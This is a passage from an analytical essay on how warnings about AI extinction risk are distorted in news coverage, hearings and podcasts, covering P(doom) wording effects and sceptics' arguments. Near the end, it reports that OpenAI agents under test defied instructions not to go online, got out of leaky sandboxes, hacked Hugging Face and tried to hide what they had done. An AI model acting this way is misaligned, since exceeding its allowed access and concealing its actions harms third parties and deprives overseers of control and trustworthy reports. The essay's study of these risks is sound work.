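On the evening of 8 September 2026, three weeks before that hearing, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had left Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that accounts of his time at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months.

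Coxon accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, and that many executives privately admit to fears they tone down for the press. He said Anthropic understood the stakes but was locked in a race because it trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He thought a remedy might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

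The posts therefore included a clear version of step 4 (the pressure of competition), a forecast of superhuman systems that could hack anything and gain real power, and a proposal. The passages quoted in news reports don't explain why such a system would want to harm anyone.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon backed him up. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, estimating the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, another research leader there, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally the most worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed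 all three statements at some length.

In its opening summary, Axios said the three had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade". That was accurate for Coxon, but Hubinger's ten-year forecast ran to 2036. Later in the same article, Axios said that nobody was warning of an imminent threat. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* noted that Hubinger's forecast covered a longer period than Coxon's.

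The summary that introduces The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* also omits Hubinger's "I personally think" and attributes to his company the belief that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Hubinger had given some grounds for this by starting with "we", but that sentence had no time limit, which came in a sentence about his own opinion. The summary also omits the 10%, as does the machine-written account in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), which keeps the admission that Anthropic has no solution.

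Changing a verb in a claim could matter more than leaving out a number. Coxon said that AI's builders believe it could kill us all. The Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* has him admitting that the companies "are aware" of it. Because people can only be aware of something true, the new verb presents a disputed belief as fact. Critics were no more careful. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* recast a warning as a threat, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* portrayed Coxon as a cartoon villain.

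Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explained Coxon's position more carefully. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on the people doing it, but he had not called it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

The reported size of the audience also changed in the retelling. The Associated Press wrote, in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, so someone who sees the same post twice can be counted twice. The resignation post had more than 115 million views when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) appeared on 9 September, and 169 million by the 13th.

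### A blunder, a sales pitch or an alarm

According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post as a terrible public relations mistake because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Others thought it was deliberate marketing, on the theory that a product dangerous enough to kill everyone must be very powerful. The first reading is about tact and doesn't show that Hubinger was wrong.

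Coxon had denied in his posts that the warning was a marketing stunt. He then told Axios that he had resigned two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a good answer to the charge against him, but it doesn't show that the company or the colleagues who stayed had nothing to gain.

The third reading was that it was simply an alarm. Axios compared it to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison shows why outsiders were shocked to hear this from someone building the technology. But an aircraft engineer could base such a figure on tests and crash records, while Hubinger's was a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Many voters took the warnings at face value. *Trump's AI stance is politically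 toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 60% thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

A few days later, Anderson Cooper of CNN turned Hubinger's sentence into a question, asking Dario Amodei, Hubinger's chief executive, whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, complains that Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic. So8res is the forum name of Nate Soares, a critic of the company who gave the talk at Harvard.

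Amodei also told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. That short answer left out a large disagreement over what to do. As paddo notes, Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei had just published an essay that called for "pacing" AI but ruled out halting training or technical progress.

It is unclear why Coxon's resignation spread so much further than earlier ones. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's. That overstates the similarity, since Leike's best-known line was about safety losing out to "shiny products" and Coxon's was about everyone dying by the end of the decade. But Sharma had also used alarming language,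 warning that "the world is in peril".

According to paddo, the difference was that senior colleagues confirmed what Coxon said. Coxon had also spoken to the press in advance, and a *Wall Street Journal* exclusive that quoted him came out 18 minutes before his thread. Lichtenberg points instead to public anger over data centres, and to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one. All of these explanations are plausible, and one case isn't enough to show which of them mattered.

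### The kinds of claim that last

People distort warnings as they pass them on, even when journalists aren't involved. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier tested this in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), using information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a disputed antibacterial agent. In chains of ten people, each person told the next about it. The messages became shorter, less accurate and increasingly different from one chain to another. People passed on their sense of how dangerous triclosan was more faithfully than the facts, because they adjusted the message to fit what they already thought. In the researchers' computer simulations, small initial leanings grew more extreme.

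This fits the way some people treated the same few sentences as a warning and others treated them as a sales pitch. It applies less well to the changes in wording, because the volunteers in a chain never saw the original message, whereas anyone on X could repost Coxon's exact words, and the writers who changed them could have copied them. The experiment also didn't test which kinds of claim last.

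In the statements compared here, numbers, confessions by insiders, incidents and analogies survived shortening best. A reporter can take any of these from a speech and use it without explaining anything else. Conditions, mechanisms and expressions of doubt are harder to use alone because each depends on another claim.

In his New York testimony, for example, Coxon said he thought that "on the current path" people were more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. The headline on Gioino's article kept "more likely than not" but dropped "on the current path". That condition gave the council something to act on, because it implied that people could change course. Without it, the claim sounds like a prediction about something the council couldn't influence.

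Numbers survived less often than the other three. Two accounts of Hubinger's post kept his confession but dropped his 10%. Liu's sentence and Fortune's headline both omit Kokotajlo's 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028, perhaps because automated research doesn't sound like a disaster. At the New York hearing, Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three", but the headline used Coxon's higher odds. A number probably survives only if it is attached to a frightening outcome, and when there are several such numbers, the most frightening has an advantage.

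All this comes from about a dozen reports on two speakers, so it shows how these losses happen and not how common they are.

### "It's just marketing"

If compression favours certain kinds of claim whichever side makes them, sceptical arguments should lose the same parts. The charge that companies talk about extinction to sell AI makes a reasonable test. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, separates three versions of it:

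- **Hype:** an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to run a business.
- **Distraction:** talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms such as plagiarism and water use.
- **Regulatory capture:** if AI is too dangerous for most companies, governments will leave it to a few large ones.

The Associated Press covered the charge in one clause, saying that sceptics see the warnings as part of a push to make the products seem all-powerful. Axios, in its report on the three Anthropic researchers, combined the charges of hype and regulatory capture in a single sentence, and neither outlet mentioned distraction.

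Each version of the accusation against insiders calls for different evidence. If the hype theory is right, customers should respond to the warnings by buying more. The distraction theory implies that coverage of present harms falls when coverage of extinction rises. The regulatory capture theory implies that the companies lobby for rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The shortened argument keeps the accusation but drops the mechanism, the part somebody could check. Doubts can also be lost, as LeCun's were in the summary of the Toronto debate.

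Alexander opposes all three theories and wrote a month after those reports, so the sceptics might put their case differently. One of his arguments is that the heads of the AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies. They therefore probably didn't invent the danger to sell a product, though the warnings could still be useful to them now. Proof of a marketing motive wouldn't settle whether the danger is real, since a company can profit from a true warning.

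Kokotajlo ended his Senate statement with a way to test the charge of regulatory capture. If the companies really slow down, he said, their progress towards automating AI research will visibly bend downwards, and people will know the talk of pacing was sincere. Neither Liu's sentence nor Fortune's headline includes this test, which is conditional and takes two steps to explain.

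## Why does the stated chance of catastrophe depend on who asks and how?

Headlines usually quote a probability without the question that produced it, and the same beliefs can produce very different numbers. Take an invented speaker who thinks that:

- there is a 50% chance that somebody builds superintelligence within ten years;
- if somebody does, there is a 40% chance that people lose control of it;
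- if they lose control, there is a 50% chance that it kills everyone.

The beliefs about control and extinction are conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of one event given that another happens. As with the five steps of the case, the speaker multiplies the probabilities to get the chance of the whole chain. Suppose for simplicity that any disaster follows soon after somebody builds the machine and can't happen any other way.

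| Question | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| If somebody builds superintelligence in the next ten years, will people lose control of it? | 40% | 40% |
| Will people lose control of AI in the next ten years? | 50% × 40% | 20% |
| If somebody builds superintelligence in the next ten years, will it kill everyone? | 40% × 50% | 20% |
| Will AI kill everyone in the next ten years? | 50% × 40% × 50% | 10% |

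The speaker's beliefs are the same in every row. A host can get a more dramatic answer by asking about the chance of losing control of AI, assuming superintelligence is built, or a calmer one by asking about the chance of extinction without assuming anything.

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, published three estimates, any of which an interviewer could fairly report as his P(doom). He gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within the same ten years.

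When Christiano joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, he described the risk in words rather than as a probability. According to Axios, he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it "without more robust alignment", in which case most people "could die". Someone who thinks the companies will solve alignment before building superintelligence could agree with this and still have a very low P(doom).

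### Seven statements, few questions

Most public figures are less explicit about their assumptions. The table gives seven well-known statements, with whatever the speaker or the reporter specified.

| Speaker | What prompted it | Event | Time span | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | A BBC interviewer asked in December 2024 if he still put the chance at one in ten | Human extinction | 30 years, in news reports | None | 10–20% |
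| Dario Amodei | An interview with Axios in 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | 25% |
| Elon Musk | Not reported | AI catastrophe, undefined | None | None | Up to 20% |
| Evan Hubinger | Nobody asked; he was replying to Jacob Coxon's posts | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None | Over 10% |
| Alex Turner | Testimony in New York | AI takeover | None | None | "Roughly one in three" |
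| Jacob Coxon | Testimony in New York | Loss of control, which "could end in human extinction" | None | "On the current path" | More likely than not |
| Yann LeCun | Not reported | AI kills everyone | None | None | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust |

Hubinger's statement is the most precise, but it still depends on an assumption about how fast AI will advance. Gaydio, a British radio station, reported that his post also called the risk from present models low. He was worried about superintelligence, which he thought might arise as AI builds smarter versions of itself. Someone who shared his view of superintelligence but expected it in 2050 would give a much lower figure for the next decade.

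In 2024 Hinton gave two estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. He said he really thought it was above 50%, but that he got 10 to 20% after allowing for the opinions of people he knew who thought it was lower. He can honestly give both figures, since it is reasonable to give weight to well-informed colleagues. But anyone who averages his public estimate of 10 to 20% with a sceptic's is partly counting the sceptics twice, because Hinton has already lowered his estimate to reflect their views.

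The risk implied by LeCun's comparison to nuclear war depends on how dangerous the listener thinks nuclear war is. In Toronto he had compared the risk from AI to that of an asteroid strike. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a thousand from nuclear war and one in a million from an asteroid or comet. On those estimates, the nuclear comparison implies a risk about a thousand times higher than the asteroid one.

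Amodei's event is the vaguest in the table, since "really, really badly" could include a disaster that people recover from. A formal definition can also include much smaller disasters than a listener would expect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that 272 researchers, surveyed by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, saw a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would have a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030. The study defined this as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and one very bad hurricane can do $100 billion in damage. The researchers gave the 12% estimate on the assumption that people would try to reduce the risk, and put the chance above 20% if they didn't.

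### "I don't know" at City Hall

On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council tried to get AI companies to state the chance of catastrophe directly. All 51 members met as a single committee for the first time since 2022 to examine the risks of AI and consider ten bills. Some of the bills would require outside approval for AI systems in the city or give whistleblowers a share of the fines companies pay. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*.

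Coxon came voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo and Turner testified remotely under subpoena. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, and Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. Google and Meta sent policy directors Alice Friend and Shane Cahill, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena. Council speaker Julie Menin, who led the hearing, planned to go to court over the company's absence, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026).

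Among the former employees, Coxon's "more likely than not" sounds much gloomier than Turner's one in three, but the two men may not disagree. Suppose Coxon puts the chance of losing control at 55% on the current path, thinks there is a 60% chance the world stays on that path, and sees no danger otherwise. His overall estimate would then be 33%, about the same as Turner's. Coxon gave no separate odds for extinction.

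Neither Gioino nor Stan reports any reasons for Turner's figure. Both give more space to his account of trying to stop Google's contract with the Pentagon. He sent 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, and Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them.

Menin then asked each company representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). The question is hard to answer because she gave no event, date or condition, and it could mean at least three things. She might have wanted the probability of the worst case, the number of people it would kill, or the chance of disaster if everything else goes wrong, which is close to 100% by definition.

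Dwyer answered, "I don't know", and added that it didn't matter whether the chance of something catastrophic was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer said companies should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Menin called the response "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage was not what mattered, and that OpenAI was committed to safety.

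Cahill said he had no precise quantifiable framework in front of him, according to BK Reader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* (2026). Menin replied that, given the risks people had raised, being unable to quantify them was "troubling at best".

Dwyer had a point, because if every plausible figure is far too high, the council doesn't need to know which one is right before it acts. But if a 1% risk is unacceptable, OpenAI still needs grounds for thinking that the models it trains carry less than that. Menin could have asked for an extremely strong case that people can control a model. Making such a case means claiming that the probability of losing control is very low, even if nobody writes the number down.

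Stan wrote that staff from all four companies "could not" put a number on the worst-case risk. But some people at Anthropic already had estimates. Amodei, the chief executive, had given his 25% a year earlier, and Hubinger had posted his less than a month before, though neither was testifying for the company at the time. A policy director who says 20% at a hearing gives lawmakers an argument for shutting the company down, and one who says 0.1% contradicts well-known colleagues, so it's probably safest to give no number. Coxon and Turner had already left their companies and had less to lose.

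The question had become more specific by that afternoon, when Clark (2026) told readers of the newsletter piece *'I don't know'* that Menin had asked about the chances that the companies' products "will kill us all". An executive might well answer that differently from a question about a catastrophic scenario, which could be a cyberattack.

### Destiny asks what the question means

One podcast guest asked what the question meant, as the company witnesses could have done. Steven Bonnell, known as Destiny, is a political streamer with millions of followers who had not read much about AI risk. In *Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End*, the host, Liron Shapira, played his P(doom) jingle about three minutes into the interview. Destiny asked whether he meant the destruction of the entire planet by AI. Shapira said that the definition varied, but that it was roughly the permanent end of humanity's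 future. Destiny then asked about the time span and whether only AI counted. Shapira told him he could take the question wherever he wanted.

Over the next hour, Destiny gave six estimates.

| Minute | Event | Time span | His estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No humans left, from any cause | 100 years | Under 1% |
| 3 | Mass death that leaves less than a tenth of humanity alive | 100 years | Probably under 5% |
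| 22 | A powerful, immoral AI disempowers humanity | 10 years | Probably under 1% |
| 49 | A "warning shot", a serious AI incident that stops short of doom | 5 to 10 years | Under 5%, then 15–25% |
| 50 | People fail to keep control after a warning shot | None | 10% |
| 59 | AI doom | 20 years | 5% |

His last answer is hard to reconcile with his first, because it was higher even though it covered only AI and the next twenty years, rather than every cause of extinction over a hundred years. If he meant extinction both times, his estimate rose at least fivefold. He did say he was raising it. But he may also have been estimating the chance of a different event, because by then the two had spent most of an hour discussing how AI might take power, and people could survive an AI takeover.

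Destiny's intermediate answers give little support for his final figure of 5%. Multiplying a 15 to 25% chance of a warning shot by a 10% chance of failing to respond gives 1.5 to 2.5%. The rest would have to come from a disaster without warning, or from the second of the two decades. Destiny did not do this calculation. He said he was "vibing it out", and that he was 90% optimistic about people keeping control because, as a human, he had to be.

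Shapira's arguments may have persuaded Destiny, who accepted most of them, including that AI could become able to overpower people and that intelligence doesn't guarantee human morality. But Shapira also hinted repeatedly at what a good answer would be. He asked whether Destiny would put the chance at "at least one percent", then asked why he wouldn't. He mentioned his own estimate of 50% about halfway through. When Destiny said 5%, Shapira cheered and told him this was the lower edge of the "sane zone". That reaction came too late to affect Destiny's answer, but future guests who watch the episode will know which numbers Shapira considers sane.

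The host, Shapira, had also given his own 50% chance of doom without a time period. When Destiny asked for one, he said roughly the next 25 years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance of getting through the first ten years would be 0.5 to the power of 10/25, or about 76%, and the chance of doom would be about 24%. Over the same decade, Shapira's estimate is therefore about 2.4 times Hubinger's minimum of 10%, although the unadjusted figure is five times as high. A constant yearly risk is a crude assumption, though, since people who fear superintelligence generally expect the danger to rise sharply when it arrives.

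### What researchers have tested

Near the end, Destiny said that people know only three probabilities, 0%, 50% and 100%, and that very sophisticated people sometimes also know 25% and 75%. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin made a similar point in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999), where they argued that many people who answer "50" to a probability question mean that they have no idea.

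Answers of 50% that mean "I don't know" can badly distort an average. If 80 people in a sample of 100 put the chance of extinction at 2% and the other 20 say 50%, the mean is 11.6%, a figure nobody gave. The median, the answer of the person in the middle, is still 2%. Axios notes that inside an AI lab, 10% can likewise be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent.

An interviewer can also influence an answer by mentioning a number first, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The BBC interviewer who mentioned one in ten may have anchored Hinton, but Hinton had used similar figures before,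 so he may just have been consistent.

The best evidence about wording in this field comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, who randomly gave respondents different versions of a question about extinction.

| What might cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
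| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

The median answer was 10% when the survey asked about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, but 5% when it asked about extinction caused by AI advances in general. The first can't be more likely than the second, because it is one of the ways the second could happen. Naming the mechanism probably brought to mind a danger that respondents to the general question had overlooked. The more specific question also drew the higher median in the previous round, in 2022, so the difference is unlikely to be a fluke. But the doubling makes the effect look larger than it is. People like round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, and the means differ by only about three percentage points.

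The wording mattered much more for step 1, the arrival of very capable AI. Researchers who were asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. The two questions aren't identical, but they are similar enough that the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how people understood them.

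The gap between the median and the mean also reflects a deep division among respondents. If half of them gave 5% or less, that half contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. A headline writer could defensibly summarize the same AI researchers' answers as a 5% or a 16% chance of extinction, but either figure alone hides this division.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking researchers for the probability of catastrophe treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan's team ran its own survey, inviting nearly 100,000 people who had published AI papers and analysing 4,260 responses.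 It asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and people answered in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation.

O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets, and it does show that few researchers had extinction at the front of their minds in 2024. But a researcher could put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3% and the 5% don't contradict each other, because the open question measured what was on researchers' minds and the 2023 survey measured what they believed. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about alignment and control separately, at 4% of responses, although some of those people may have been thinking of extinction too.

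The most dramatic result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2% on an ordinary percentage scale. When the question used a scale of odds such as "1 in 1,000" and gave examples of rare events like being killed by lightning, the median was about 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

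The new format changed the scale and the examples together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. On a percentage scale, 1% is the smallest whole number above zero, so people who mean "almost certainly not" may choose 1% or 2%. But the examples may also have acted as anchors, since anyone who has just read about lightning will be thinking of tiny probabilities. Many respondents probably had no settled number in mind and worked one out from what was on the page, so their answers don't establish that the public isn't worried. The graduates weren't specialists, and people who forecast for a living may give steadier answers.

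The evidence that interviewers change the answer is much weaker. In the surveys, researchers could compare groups who saw different questions. Destiny had only one conversation, and nobody knows what he would have said to a host who cheered an answer of 0.1%. Nor does anyone know what Sam Altman would have told the Senate in 2023 if Richard Blumenthal had not mentioned jobs. Anchoring is a good reason to suspect that hosts and senators influence the answers they get, but testing this properly would require many guests and hosts who follow different scripts.

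### Is it worth asking at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wishes people would stop asking for P(doom). He would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. Someone who answers "a worldwide ban on training larger models" reveals far more about how they think the danger works than someone who answers "90%". In a 2008 essay, he also advised more generally against presenting a judgement reached without numbers as a probability, because it then looks more exact than it is.

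He is right that a single figure hides the reasons behind it. One person might think superintelligence has only a 10% chance of arriving but would certainly kill everyone if it did. Another might be sure it is coming but give it only a 10% chance of killing everyone. Both have a P(doom) of 10%. The first would be reassured by signs that progress is slowing, while the second cares mostly about whether alignment research succeeds.

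But it isn't clear whose policy Yudkowsky's question is about, and a treaty, an American law and a decision by one company are very different things. Nor is it clear whether the policy has to remove the risk or only reduce it to 1%, or how to answer if three weak measures would work only in combination. People who defend the use of probabilities add that anyone deciding what to work on needs at least a rough idea of how likely a takeover is. Verbal answers are no clearer, because "unlikely" can mean 30% to one person and 1% to another.

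One compromise is to ask for both the chance of catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence soon with current methods and the overall chance. That would have helped at City Hall, where Coxon gave a conditional estimate and Turner may have given an overall one. Reporters may still quote the conditional number as if it were the overall one, as Fortune's headline did with Coxon's.

Shapira told Destiny that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% should support much the same policies as someone who puts it at 80%, which is close to what Dwyer told the council. But at 5%, Shapira said, the argument for going ahead because of AI's enormous benefits starts to make some sense, and he was "somewhat sympathetic" to it. If he is right, the number matters most to policy when it lies between a few per cent and practically nothing. It is also least reliable in that range, since the graduates'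 median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when they were given a different scale and a few examples.

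## How does the case against catastrophe fare in these formats?

Many people who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe have no P(doom). Some think the chance is too small to be worth estimating, and others think nobody can justify a figure. Sceptics also disagree about why the worry is mistaken. A reporter who wants "a sceptic" for balance has to pick one argument, and readers may assume it is the whole case.

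### "Zero concerns"

Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs after his time at Meta, still thinks current methods won't produce a machine that takes over. He gave his reasons in Seoul on 12 October 2026, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, understands too little of the real world, and outside mathematics and software mostly reproduces knowledge people have already gathered. He also argued that because AI improves gradually in many separate fields, no superhuman machine can suddenly appear and take charge.

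The exception for mathematics and software is large, because people who expect AI to take over AI research, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, expect it to begin with those skills. Gradual progress is not completely reassuring either, since Max Tegmark warned in Toronto that people might hand over control bit by bit. But LeCun's doubts about current methods have had plenty of support. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, done before the advances of 2026, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in all areas.

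In Seoul, LeCun sounded more relaxed about existing systems than he had in Toronto, where he conceded that they might be uncontrollable. He said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. That addresses what a chatbot says, but the attack on Hugging Face involved actions by agents.

In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun had blamed the attack on OpenAI's sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain AI agents during tests, which he called "leaky and horribly designed". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, writes that they had defied explicit instructions not to go online. The two accounts are consistent only if LeCun meant that the agents had been told to do well on a test and used whatever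 means they found. That is the kind of failure step 2 of the case for catastrophe describes. Although leaky sandboxes explain how the agents got out, they don't explain why the agents tried to hide what they had done.

Forlini's headline leaves out this reasoning and reports only that LeCun calls Dario Amodei "deluded" and has "zero concerns" about extinction. In the article, LeCun has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents, and is not worried "at all" about extinction. The difference is small, but it shows that a flat dismissal is as easy to shorten as a flat warning, and that a headline can also attach a sceptic's words to a different subject.

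Something similar happened to Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, when the French newspaper *Libération* interviewed him. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Cerf (2026) suggested to him that he had long called the concept of superintelligence absurd. "Not absurd," Jordan replied, "but let's say it's a science-fiction term." The interview's title became "Superintelligence is science fiction".

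Gary Marcus, whom reporters often group with LeCun, now concedes more than LeCun does. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) writes that superintelligence doesn't exist yet but presumably will one day. His main objection is that even if a superintelligent machine wanted power and nobody could unplug it, someone would still have to explain how it would kill everyone, and he says he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. That is a reasonable challenge to a forecast of extinction, but it matters less to a forecast that people will survive and permanently lose power.

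### As normal as electricity

Another group of critics expects AI to change the world, but only as fast as institutions change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and object to treating AI as akin to a separate species.

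The label "normal technology" spread more easily than the explanation of it. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain that normal "doesn't mean mundane or predictable". They also said that readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood it, since the thesis doesn't require AI to stop improving.

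So the advances of 2026 didn't refute it, and its authors have kept to it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research group called STABL. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they see a growing gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended ones. In their first test of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If that gap persists, the gains in mathematics and software that LeCun concedes may not carry over to running a research programme.

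Kapoor and colleagues plot opinions about AI by how seriously a person takes its power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks in its way. Many AI executives score high on the first and low on the second, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main protection. People who want to keep existing institutions as they are score low on the first and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years, so they would ask how to make trials faster without reducing safety.

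If effects arrive slowly, people have more time to notice a misaligned system and correct it, which weakens step 5. But a system that gains power by hacking doesn't need to wait for anyone to adopt it. Hugging Face, for example, had not chosen to use OpenAI's agents. Kapoor and colleagues would answer that alignment is only one defence among many. They want resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central. Whether resilience is enough depends on how far the attacker's abilities exceed the defender's, and we can learn little about that gap from slow adoption in hospitals and law firms.

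This position suits a hearing fairly well, because reforming institutions is a lawmaker's job, but it suits a debate badly. On the Toronto motion, answering yes would put Kapoor on the side of people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and answering no would suggest that he sees little need for defences. In a news clip, "it depends on institutions" has no event, date or victim, and a reporter must first explain what a bottleneck is.

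### Refusing to give a number

Narayanan and Kapoor also have the fullest objection to P(doom) itself. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) goes through the ways a forecaster could justify a figure to someone who doubts it:

- **From past cases:** Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. No past event is similar enough to extinction by AI.
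- **From a theory:** Astronomers can work out the chance of a huge asteroid impact from the physics and the record of small ones. No comparable model exists for technological progress and government.
- **From judgement:** What remains is a personal estimate, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They illustrate the last point with a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

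An excellent record on other questions, such as elections, doesn't show whether a forecaster's 1% for extinction should be one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to explain why. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. If they predict different sets of events, ranging from near-impossible to near-certain, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between forecast and outcome. If both predict the same events, luck affects them equally and the number falls to roughly 100,000, which is still far more than any person is likely to make.

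But this argument undermines low estimates as well as high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments don't worry much about alien invasions, but ignoring a danger also takes some judgement of how likely it is. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to critics who want to set extinction aside, defends the risk-management principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. Applying that principle takes at least a rough probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can supply. They think it would be illegitimate for a government to impose burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing open AI models, based on a guess it can't explain. That is a good reason to demand more than a number before banning something, but a much weaker reason to oppose light measures such as reporting accidents.

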